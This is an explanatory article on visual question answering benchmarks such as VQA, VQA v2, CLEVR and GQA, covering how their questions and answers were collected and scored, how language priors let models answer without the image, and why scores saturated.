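# Visual question answering benchmarks: what VQA, GQA and CLEVR measure, and why their scores saturated

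## What is a visual question answering benchmark?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image, usually with a word or a short phrase. For example, given a photograph of a dinner table and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", a model should reply with the number. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which set out the free-form version of the task, also gives the examples "What color are her eyes?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" A benchmark for the task consists of a fixed collection of images, questions and reference answers, together with a scoring rule, so that research groups can compare different models on the same questions. VQA is also the name of the benchmark dataset that Agrawal and colleagues released.

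Older computer vision tests fixed the task in advance. In the yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, a model had to choose the right one of 1,000 labels for each photograph (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*). In VQA, the task depends on the question, and two questions about the same picture may have little in common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) lists several smaller tasks within VQA: recognising an object ("What is behind the chair?"), counting ("How many dogs are there?"), judging a scene ("Is it raining?") and judging an attribute ("Is the person happy?"). The VQA challenges won the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, a computer vision award, for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research", according to the project's website.

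### Splits, scores and baselines

Dataset builders usually divide their questions into training, validation and test sets. Researchers fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions of it, and keep the test set for the final score so that the score doesn't reflect tuning to the test questions. For example, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) put 70,000 of the images in *CLEVR* into training and 15,000 each into validation and test. They designed every experiment on the validation set and then ran each model once on the test set.

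This scheme suited the models of 2015, neural networks that learned the task from the benchmark's own training questions. Current vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, have usually been trained on enormous amounts of web material before they are trained or tested on a benchmark. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that outsiders cannot inspect this material, and that many newer test questions come from exams, textbooks and public web pages, so a model's training data may already have included some of them.

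The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. In an open-ended test, the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with the reference answers. Agrawal and colleagues required an exact match apart from capitals, punctuation and articles, so "joyful" is marked wrong if every annotator wrote "happy". In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list. The VQA dataset offered 18 options per question, some of them guesses by people who had not seen the image. Scores from the two formats are not comparable because the list makes the task easier. The same neural network scored 57.75% on the open-ended questions and 62.70% when given the options.

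An accuracy figure also needs a baseline for comparison. The most informative is the image-free baseline, the score a model gets when it sees the question but not the image. Agrawal and colleagues found that people answered 40.81% of the questions correctly without the image and 83.30% with it, a gain of more than 40 points. People fell short of 100% largely because annotators often word their answers differently. The best image-free network scored 50.39%, and the same network with access to the image scored 57.75%, a gain of about seven points.

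The network guessed better than people did because it had learned from the training questions which answers tend to go with which wordings. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for "What color is the banana?" even without the image. A regularity that lets a model guess from the wording alone is called a language prior.

### Why researchers wanted the task

Around 2014 and 2015, the popular way to combine vision and language was captioning, in which a model writes a sentence describing a picture. Some of the results looked impressive. In *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) discuss a machine-written caption about a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree. The caption seems to show that the program found the giraffe, the grass and the tree and worked out how they related, but they found many similar giraffe pictures in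 the training data that the same sentence would fit. The data came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each.

A simple program exploits this. Given a new photograph, it gathers the captions of similar-looking training photographs and returns the one that most resembles the rest. Human judges rated 21.6% of these borrowed captions as good as or better than a caption that a person had written for the image. More advanced captioning systems reached 27.3%, less than six points higher, and Zitnick and colleagues concluded that captioning could reward systems with no deep understanding of a scene. Agrawal and colleagues also argued that a coarse grasp of the scene, combined with statistics about which words follow which, is enough to produce a reasonable caption.

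Captions are also hard to score automatically, because people can describe the same picture in different but correct ways. One person writes "A man holding a beer bottle" and another mentions the white T-shirt or the black curly hair. Answers to questions are much easier to check, since 89.32% of the answers about photographs in the VQA dataset are a single word. Questions also cover details that captions leave out. Agrawal and colleagues found that people given a human-written caption instead of the image answered 57.47% of a sample of questions correctly, compared with 83.30% for people who could see the image.

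Zitnick and colleagues had helped to build the dataset they were arguing for, so their enthusiasm deserves some skepticism. But they also warned that people might find solutions that do not require "true AI".

### The forerunners

Two groups had reached a similar idea a little earlier. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman et al., 2015) takes its name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. It proposes a program that produces a series of yes/no questions about a photograph. A human operator supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The vision system then answers, is told the correct answer, and receives the next question. In a street-scene example from Brown University (2015), the program might establish that there is a person in one part of the photo, then that there is a second person, and then ask "Are person1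 and person2 talking?"

The program chooses each question so that, given all the earlier answers, yes and no are almost equally likely. Guessing therefore earns about half marks. The questions have a fixed form that a computer can read directly, so the system under test needs no skill with language. Geman and colleagues could therefore say that their test was only about vision. The drawbacks were that it needed a human operator for the images and covered only a narrow range of questions. Stuart Geman, one of the designers, told Brown University that researchers tend to "teach to the test", and that it might be wise to keep the test just out of reach of current systems.

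Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, introduced DAQUAR, a dataset closer to the later benchmarks. It has 1,449 images of indoor scenes and 12,468 questions and answers written by five people. The questions were unrestricted, but the answers had to be basic colours, numbers, objects from 894 categories, or combinations of these. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015), which introduced another early dataset, COCO-QA, still described DAQUAR as the only public dataset of its kind.

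DAQUAR was hard for the programs of its time. Malinowski and Fritz's program scored 7.86% on the human-written questions, against 4.4% for always giving the most common answer. People scored only 50.20%, an early sign that strict marking penalises reasonable answers. Malinowski and Fritz also tried a score that gave partial credit for related words, such as 0.94 for "carton" when the correct answer was "box". Because it also gave 0.82 to "stove" for "fire extinguisher", they sharply reduced the credit for any pair whose similarity score fell below a chosen threshold.

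The program had two halves. One turned the image into a list of facts about objects, colours and positions, and the other worked out answers from that list. The program answered nearly 60% of simple, template-based questions correctly when people had labelled the objects. Accuracy fell to 11.25% when a vision algorithm did the labelling, so most of the errors came from the vision half.

### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

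That experiment separates two abilities that a single accuracy figure combines, and there is a third. A photograph might show three people at a table with one pepperoni pizza cut into eight slices.

- "What color is the tablecloth?" is a question of perception, which means getting facts out of the image: what is there, how many, what colour, where, what the text says.
- "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", which is a real question from the VQA dataset, calls for knowledge. The topping is in plain view, but nothing in the picture shows that pepperoni is meat.
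- "Can everyone at the table have the same number of slices?" calls for reasoning, which means deriving an answer from several facts by steps. The model has to count the people, count the slices, divide, and notice the remainder.

Even these examples don't isolate a single ability. A model that mistakes pepperoni for tomato will get the vegetarian question wrong even if it knows which foods are vegetarian. A model that miscounts the slices as nine will answer yes to the last question even if its arithmetic is correct. Many real questions mix the abilities more thoroughly. To decide whether someone has 20/20 vision, a model must look for glasses, know what they are for, and draw the conclusion.

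A wrong answer does not reveal why the model failed. Johnson and colleagues raised this problem in 2016, asking whether models were failing at recognition, at reasoning or for lack of common sense. They designed CLEVR so that common sense could not help and recognition would be easy. The problem remains in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of simple visual perception, which lists misread facts, ambiguous language, missing background knowledge and faulty reasoning as possible causes of the same error. Right answers can also mislead. *Do You See Me* (2025) paired a perception question with a reasoning question on each image, and in several cases models answered the reasoning question correctly but missed the visual fact it seemed to depend on.

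### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates better models from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text-only benchmarks, sets two conditions for saturation. The differences between the top models must be too small to distinguish from chance variation, and their scores must be close to the ceiling. If the top models are bunched together at a low level, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The ceiling can be below 100%, because faulty answer keys and disagreement among annotators lower even an excellent model's score. Saturation can also affect only part of a test. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, from lightweight to flagship, on 23,250 questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90%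 on 49.7% of the questions. If a test is a valid measure of a task, saturation means that models can now do the task. Much of the dispute over VQA, CLEVR and GQA is about whether they were valid measures.

### The main benchmarks

The four benchmarks in the table date from 2015 to 2019. People wrote the questions for the VQA dataset and its successor VQA v2, which *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) described before its full release in 2017. Johnson and colleagues, for CLEVR, and later Hudson and Manning (2019), for GQA, generated their questions by computer from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning took most of their scene graphs from *Visual Genome* (2016), a collection of densely annotated photographs.

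Harder benchmarks followed, and they test different abilities. Yuan and colleagues classify MMMU, a set of college-level questions, under expert knowledge; MathVista under science and mathematics reasoning; and BLINK under visual perception.

| Benchmark | Year | Images | Source of questions | Size | What it was meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA dataset | 2015 | COCO photographs and clip-art scenes | Crowd workers trying to stump a "smart robot" | 254,721 images, about 764,000 questions | Free-form questions that need vision, language and common sense |
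| CLEVR | 2016 | Computer-rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes | Program, from templates | 100,000 images, about 1 million questions | Reasoning in steps, with easy recognition and no outside knowledge |
| VQA v2 | 2017 | COCO photographs | Questions from the VQA dataset, most with a second, similar photograph that changes the answer | 204,721 images, 1,105,904 questions | Whether a model uses the image instead of guessing from the wording |
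| GQA | 2019 | Photographs from COCO and Flickr | Program, from scene graphs | 113,000 images, 22 million questions (1.7 million in the balanced set) | Reasoning in steps about real scenes |

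## How was the VQA dataset collected and scored?

Agrawal and colleagues built the VQA dataset by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online tasks, to write questions about pictures and other workers there to answer them. The instructions given to the question writers and the rule that turns ten people's answers into a mark matter most for interpreting the scores.

### The pictures and the questions

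The dataset contains 204,721 photographs from COCO. These suited the task because they tend to show several objects in a detailed setting, which gives people plenty to ask about. Agrawal and colleagues added 50,000 clip-art scenes so that researchers could study reasoning without first recognising objects in messy real photographs. Workers made the scenes by dragging in items from a library of 20 paper-doll people with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, 31 animals, and more than 100 objects.

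In pilot studies, Agrawal and colleagues asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering. They kept the robot version because it produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already name and locate every object in the picture and recognise the type of scene, people's expressions, and the colours and textures of things. Workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question that it probably could not answer but that anyone looking at the picture could answer easily. They also had to avoid questions that people could answer without the picture.

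Each picture has three questions, each written by a different person. The second and third writers saw the earlier questions and a note that the robot already knew the answers to those, which encouraged them to ask something new. The dataset contains 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clip-art scenes.

The workers did not always take the robot's supposed abilities into account. Almost 9% of the questions about photographs begin with "what color", even though the robot was supposed to know the colour of everything.

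### Ten answers to each question

Ten workers, none of whom had written the question, answered it while looking at the picture. They were told to answer with a brief, matter-of-fact phrase and no opinions. Each worker also reported whether they thought their answer was correct, choosing "no", "maybe" or "yes". People who could not see the picture gave three more answers to each question, which Agrawal and colleagues used to score how well humans could answer without the image.

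Before releasing the data, the project ran the questions and answers through Bing's spelling checker, according to VQA's *Download* page.

Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers per question because people often disagree. The average question about a photograph received 2.70 different answers. Some answers differed only in wording, but people also gave opposite answers to yes/no questions. Answers varied even when every annotator felt confident. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) found in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* that all ten annotators gave the same answer to only 35% of the validation questions about photographs.

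The answers are also unevenly distributed. About 38% of the questions about photographs have a yes/no answer, and 58.83% of those answers are "yes". About 12% have a number as the answer, and 26.04% of those numbers are "2". A program can therefore score many points by guessing the most common answers.

### Four test sets

The questions about photographs are split into 248,349 for training, 121,512 for validation and 244,302 for testing. The project published the training and validation answers but kept the test answers private, so researchers had to upload their model's answers to a server that scored them.

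Private answers do not fully prevent a team from tuning its model to the test. A team that uploads fifty versions and reports the best one has used the test set to choose its model. The organisers therefore copied COCO's practice of dividing the test photographs into four parts. VQA (2016) published these rules for the first annual challenge:

- Test-dev was for debugging and experiments, with up to ten submissions a day.
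- Test-standard was the default for results in papers and for the public leaderboard.
- Test-challenge decided the winners of the competition.
- Test-reserve was a check on the others. The organisers never revealed scores on it, but a method that did much better on test-standard than on test-reserve would prompt an investigation.

On the main evaluation server, each user could upload one set of results a day and five in total. The clip-art part of the dataset had a single test set of 20,000 scenes.

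Published scores for the same model can therefore differ slightly. For example, the best model in the extended version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper scored 58.16% on test-standard, about 0.4 points higher than on test-dev.

### The marking rule

For an open-ended question, the score for an answer depends on how many annotators gave the same one:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

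An answer earns full marks if at least three people gave it. The scoring program first cleans up the model's answer and the human answers in the same way. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it makes the text lowercase, removes articles and most punctuation, turns number words into digits, and restores missing apostrophes, so that "dont" becomes "don't". It keeps the colon in a time such as 2:50. It does not treat synonyms, or singular and plural forms, as the same answer. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that under exact matching, a model that answers "dog" when the reference is "dogs" scores no better than one that answers "zebra".

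Agrawal and colleagues decided against partial credit for related words, which Malinowski and Fritz had tried, because measures of word similarity often treat "left" and "right" as similar.

The actual calculation compares the model's answer with nine of the ten annotators at a time, leaving out a different one each time, and averages the ten scores. This treats models the same way as people, whose scores come from comparing each annotator with the other nine.

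This slightly changes the value of each match. Suppose three of the ten annotators gave the model's answer. In seven of the ten rounds, all three remain and the score is 1. In the other three rounds, one is missing and the score is 2/3. The average is 0.9. By the same arithmetic, one match scores 0.3, two score 0.6, and four or more score 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What color is the wall?" Six annotators say "white", two say "tan", one says "cream" and one says "off-white".

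| Answer | Annotators who gave it | Score for a model that gives it | Score for an annotator who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| "tan" | 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| "cream" | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "off-white" | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The answer "white" matches at least five annotators in every round, so it scores 1. The answer "tan" scores 2/3 in the eight rounds that include both "tan" annotators and 1/3 in the two rounds that include only one, so its average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6.

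The annotators score lower than the model on average, because each annotator's answer is compared with those of the other nine. The six who said "white" each score 1. The two who said "tan" each match one other annotator and score 1/3. The two who said "cream" and "off-white" match no one and score 0. The average of the ten scores is (6 + 2/3) / 10, or about 0.67.

A model that always gives the most common answer would therefore outscore a typical person on this question, 1 to 0.67, even if all ten people saw the wall clearly. The human score of 83.30% on photographs is an average of such individual scores, so a model could exceed it by learning which word most people would choose, without being any better at seeing.

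### The multiple-choice version

The multiple-choice version used the same rule and gave 18 options for each question. One was the most common of the ten human answers, and others were the guesses made without seeing the image. Ten more were the most popular answers in the whole dataset, which for photographs are "yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green". Any remaining options were answers to randomly chosen questions.

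The options include popular answers to disguise the question type. If "yes" and "no" appeared only in the options for yes/no questions, a model could work out the type from the options alone. More than one of the 18 options can earn marks, because they may include several of the ten annotators' answers.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested people on this version, with three workers answering each of 3,000 questions about photographs. Individual workers averaged 88.53%, while the majority answer scored 91.54%. It did better because combining several people's answers filters out the unusual ones, as in the worked example.

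### Where the rule is too generous or too strict

Because three or four matches are enough for full marks, two opposite answers can both earn them. The 2016 survey found that for more than 13% of yes/no questions, over three annotators had answered "yes" and over three had answered "no". As a result, a program that always answers "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. A model's score on these questions therefore means little unless it is well above 71%.

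On other questions, a full score is impossible because no answer came from three or more annotators. This was true of more than 59% of the "why" questions. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the question about a clip-art scene was "Why is the boy on the right freaking out?" Three of the answers were "his friend is hurt", "other boy fell down" and "someone fell". No two of these match, although they describe much the same event.

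People who could see the photograph scored only 21.50% on "why" questions, while a simple network without access to the photograph scored 16.24%. The gap is so small that these questions can hardly distinguish good vision from none, but they make up only 1.20% of the questions about photographs.

The agreement ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given that annotators disagree. As the worked example shows, it can be higher than the human score. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model choosing perfectly from a list of 3,129 common answers would score 92.9% on the validation questions of the later VQA v2. The list has no answer for about 2% of the questions, which accounts for some of the missing seven points, but disagreement between annotators probably accounts for most of them.

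They also checked how many good answers the rule rejects. Five people judged each answer from two models on samples from several datasets, and an answer counted as correct if at least four approved it. Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher by this measure than under the rule. In one example from VQA v2, a model answered "What color is the plane?" with "white and blue", which was right, but the annotators had all written "white". The rule underrated models that write their own answers more than models that choose from a fixed list, because free writing produces more varied wording. On most datasets, it also underrated models more if they had trained on a different dataset, since they had not learned the expected style of answer. A model can therefore score higher by learning how the annotators phrase their answers.

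Jolly and colleagues suggested an alternative that gives the most common answer full marks, even if few people chose it, and scores every other answer in proportion. In their example, a question about how someone had cut some vegetables, four people answered "diced" and two answered "cubed". "Cubed" earns 0.6 under the official rule and 0.5 under theirs. When they scored one standard model on the VQA dataset both ways, the average fell only slightly, from 54.2% to 52.3%. This is some reassurance that the choice of rule has little effect on overall scores, although the change may be small partly because the alternative raises some marks and lowers others.

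### The first results

The first models are now only of historical interest, but their scores show how well a program could do with very little vision. The best one in the extended paper used VGGNet, a neural network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, to turn each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. A second network, an LSTM, read the question word by word and turned it into another list. The model converted both lists to 1,024 numbers each and multiplied them together number by number. A final network used the result to choose one of the 1,000 most common answers in the training and validation data.

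The model could therefore only give answers from that list, although the list covered 82.67% of the human answers. Doubling the list to 2,000 answers raised the score by less than half a point.

The table gives open-ended scores on photographs, in per cent. The models' scores are from test-dev and the human scores are from test-standard.

| Method | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
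| Always answer "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Image alone | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Commonest answer for each type of question | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Copy the answer to a similar training question | 42.70 | 71.89 | 24.36 | 21.94 |
| Question alone, best network | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and image, best network | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

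The network given only the image scored lower than a program that always answers "yes". Without the question, its input didn't indicate whether the answer should be a colour, a number or an animal. Goyal and colleagues later built VQA v2 in response to the high score of the question-only network.

Adding the image raised the score by about 13 points on "other" questions, but by only about two points on yes/no questions and two on number questions. Results from a simpler network, which treated the question as little more than a collection of words, suggest why. Adding the image raised that network's accuracy from 37.96% to 81.12% on "what sport" questions and from 23.12% to 59.70% on "what animal" questions. On "how many" questions, its accuracy fell from 43.78% to 40.33%, while people scored 86.32%. VGGNet's summary described the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognise a tennis match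 but not to count the spectators.

Scores rose quickly at first. The best model in the original 2015 conference paper scored 54.06% on test-standard, compared with 58.16% in the extended version. By October 2016, the highest open-ended score in the survey was 66.5%, from a group of models trained with extra data, which was still almost 17 points below the human score.

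## How many questions can be answered without seeing the image?

The best network given only the question scored 50.39% on the VQA dataset. A similar network scored 44.26% on VQA v2, which its builders designed to make guessing harder. In a January 2026 audit, models answered over 70% of VQA v2 questions without the image. That figure is much higher mainly because the audit counted a question as answerable if any of 27 models got it right, while the other two figures are the scores of single models.

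### Where language priors come from

Some answers are predictable from general knowledge, since most bananas are yellow and most toilets are white. Others are predictable because of the particular photographs in COCO, which show "a surprising number of people surfing and playing Wii", as Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions in the VQA dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many".

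Some answers are also predictable because workers wrote the questions while looking at the picture. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question.

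*Yin and Yang* (Zhang and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect on yes/no questions about the clip-art scenes. A model without access to the scene scored 78.90%, and the best model with access scored 79.20%. Zhang and colleagues then asked people to edit each scene so that the answer to its question changed, and trained the same models on the balanced set. On the original test questions, the model without the scene scored 60.80% and the one with it scored 72.80%, so access to the scene now raised the score by 12 points instead of 0.3. Both models did worse than before because they could no longer learn the priors that the test still contained.

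### A second photograph for each question

Photographs are hard to edit in this way, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. For each question in the VQA dataset, they used VGGNet to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker saw these photographs, the question and its answer, and had to pick a photograph for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the new photograph shows a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common reply became the new answer.

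VQA v2 pairs many of its questions with two similar photographs for which the correct answers differ. If the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, a model that sees only the question will give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

To keep a model from answering without the image, the answers have to vary among questions with the same wording. Balancing them over the whole dataset is not enough. Suppose that half of all the answers are "yes" and half are "no", but the answer to every "Is there a" question is "yes" and the answer to every "Is the man" question is "no". A model that reads only the first three words of each question would score 100%.

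Entropy measures the variety of answers. For answers with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. A yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. If "yes" is correct 98% of the time, as with "Is there a clock", the entropy is only 0.14 bits. Goyal and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words, calculated the entropy of the answers in each group, and averaged the results. The average was 56% higher in the new dataset than in the old one.

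The balancing was incomplete. Workers marked 22% of the questions "not possible" because none of the 24 photographs was suitable. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar photographs to contain it, or the unusual answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. These questions kept only their original photograph, so some of the strongest priors survived. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answerers gave the same majority answer as for the original, either because people disagreed or because the worker who chose the new photograph had made a mistake.

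Goyal and colleagues then trained several models on the old and new datasets. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the validation questions. HieCoAtt learns which parts of the image and which words to focus on, and MCB won the 2016 VQA challenge.

| Model | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new (same amount of data), tested on new | Trained on all of new, tested on new |
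|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |

MCB's score fell by about six points when the test changed, and Goyal and colleagues took this as evidence that models had been exploiting priors. The question-only model's score fell by about seven points, which supports their reading. MCB's lead over it hardly changed (12.2 points on the old test and 12.8 on the new one), so MCB seems to have lost the points it had earned by guessing and kept those it earned from the image. Training on all of the new data widened the lead to 16.1 points, which suggests that the balanced data taught the model to use the image more.

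The models were still poor at telling the paired photographs apart. After training on the old dataset, HieCoAtt answered both halves of a pair correctly 13.5% of the time and gave the same answer to both 59.9% of the time. Training on the new dataset raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%.

The question-only model scored 44.26% on the official test-standard questions after training on both the training and validation sets. It got 67.01% on yes/no questions, 31.55% on numbers and 27.37% on everything else. Its yes/no score is less than six points higher than the 61.20% a program gets by always answering "yes".

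### Different answers in training and test

Even in VQA v2, a prior learned from the training questions still helps on the test set, because both sets have the same mix of answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed that advantage with new splits of VQA and VQA v2, called VQA-CP for "changing priors".

VQA-CP pools the training and validation questions from the VQA dataset, whose test answers are private, and groups them by question type and answer. For example, "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group and those with the answer "black" form another. It then assigns each whole group to either training or test, until the test set holds about a third of the questions. The groups are chosen so that nearly all the words in the test questions also appear in training. Both sets use the same kind of photographs. In VQA-CP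 v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

Every existing model tested did much worse on the VQA-CP test set than on the ordinary VQA v2 validation set. The table shows both scores for each model, trained each time on the matching training set.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no questions in VQA v2 | Yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 |
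|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) was a widely used model that picks out relevant regions of the image in several passes. On yes/no questions, all three models scored below chance, so the training answers were pushing them toward wrong answers.

It is debatable how much the drop in accuracy shows about the models' ability to recognise what is in an image. A person who had seen only white plates would also lean towards "white" for a plate in poor light, and that would ordinarily be sensible. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues accept this, and suggest that future models should fall back on knowledge of the world, such as that grass is usually green, when they are unsure what an image shows. But the size of the drop is hard to explain if the models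 had mostly been reading their answers off the images, since the images had not changed.

The paper that introduced VQA-CP also presented GVQA, a model based on SAN that recognises what is in the image separately from working out which kind of answer the question needs. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, about six points above SAN, but 48.24% on ordinary VQA v2, about four points below SAN.

Many researchers then designed models to do well on VQA-CP, but Teney and colleagues found that most of the progress was suspect. Because each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, the answers in the test are roughly the reverse of those in training. If "no" is the usual training answer to "Is there a" questions, "yes" will be the usual test answer. A method can exploit this reversal to score higher without getting better at interpreting images.

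One program ignores the image and almost all of the question. It counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, inverts the frequencies so that rare answers become likely, and picks an answer at random using those inverted frequencies. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison scored 72.78% and 31.12%. It scored almost nothing on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for a random pick to succeed.

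A second trick was to take an ordinary trained model and block its highest-scoring answer. This raised its yes/no score from 42.98% to 82.44%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the answers had not been reversed, the same trick cut the yes/no score from 79.45% to 44.12%.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. Most groups tuned their models on the test set because VQA-CP has no validation set. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and reversing the training priors does little harm. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on data with and without changed priors, and concentrating on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. Their objection applies to the later improvements on VQA-CP. It doesn't affect the original finding that models without special preparation lose much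 of their accuracy when the priors change.

### The DatBench audit

The models in these experiments learned their priors from the benchmark's own training questions, while current vision-language models also bring priors from the vast amounts of text they have read. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how many test questions models can answer from such priors alone. They work at DatologyAI, a training-data curation company, and argue that tests need the same kind of curation. Their cleaned-up test collection is called DatBench.

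They gathered 33 datasets covering nine abilities, including chart reading, counting, mathematics and general question answering. They ran 27 models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, from families such as Qwen and InternVL. The largest commercial models are not among them. The work had four steps:

- They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones where possible. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.
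- They gave all 27 models the questions without the images, and removed those that too many models answered correctly.
- They collected the questions that every model got wrong with the image, and had GPT-5.2 check the answer key. This removed only 0.7% of the VQA v2 questions, but 24.3% of those in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level test MMMU.
- From the remaining questions, they selected those with high item discrimination, which means that success on the question goes strongly with success on the whole test.

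The second step removed about 54% of the questions. The share ranged from 16.43% for diagrams and tables to 72.07% for general question answering. Some of the removed questions can be answered from knowledge alone, such as how many stages there are in a mosquito's development. Some contain all the information needed to answer them, such as how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. Others have a stereotyped answer, such as "What color is the toilet?" from VQA v2.

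The claim that over 70% of VQA v2 can be answered without the image comes from the 72.07% figure. That figure covers a pool of 220,413 questions, which also includes MMMU-Pro and MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general abilities. VQA v2 contributes 214,354 of the questions, or 97%. Depending on how many of the other 6,059 can be answered without the image, the share for VQA v2 alone must be between 71.3% and 74.1%.

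### Does the 70% figure hold up?

The figure depends on how many of the 27 models must succeed before a question counts as answerable. Joshi and colleagues set this threshold separately for each dataset. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about a quarter of the models would guess right by chance, so the threshold for MMMU-Pro is 6. For the two counting datasets it is 4 or 6, because the answers are usually small numbers.

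The appendix lists a threshold of 1 for VQA v2. Joshi and colleagues use this strict value for open-ended questions because they consider a model very unlikely to guess the exact wording of the answer. That is reasonable for a question about a chart, but about 38% of the VQA v2 validation questions are yes/no, judging by the scores for each answer type that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues published. By the reasoning used for MMMU-Pro, a question with two possible answers would have a threshold of 13.

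Joshi and colleagues' own criticism of multiple-choice tests includes the formula that shows the problem. If M models guess at random among N equally likely answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. For a yes/no question and 27 models, this is 1 − (1/2)^27, so about one question in 134 million would survive. It is also unclear what the threshold means. According to the main description, a question is removed if a single model solves it, but the figure captions refer to questions solved by more models than the threshold, which would mean at least two. The table gives the chance of removal both ways.

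| Equally likely answers | Chance that at least 1 of 27 guesses is right | Chance that at least 2 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 3.0% |

Real models do not guess independently. They were trained on much of the same text, so they tend to give the same answer, and a question survives if all 27 wrongly answer "yes". The formula therefore exaggerates the effect of luck. Still, one or two of the 27 models giving a different answer from the rest is enough to remove a yes/no question.

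The paired photographs make this worse. Suppose the question is "Is the dog asleep?", and the dog is asleep in one photograph and awake in the other. Without looking, a model that says "yes" is right about the first, and a model that says "no" is right about the second. Both questions then count as answerable without the image, although nobody could know which answer goes with which photograph without seeing them.

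The pairs also limit what a single model could score without seeing the image. About 93,000 of the 214,354 validation questions come from the second photographs, and the answer changed in about 91% of those cases. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question must get one wrong in each of these pairs, or about 84,500 in all, so it could answer at most 61% correctly. The limit is approximate, because the marking rule can give credit for two different answers to one question, but it makes "over 70%" unlikely to describe any one model. The question-only networks of 2016 scored about 43% on the same questions.

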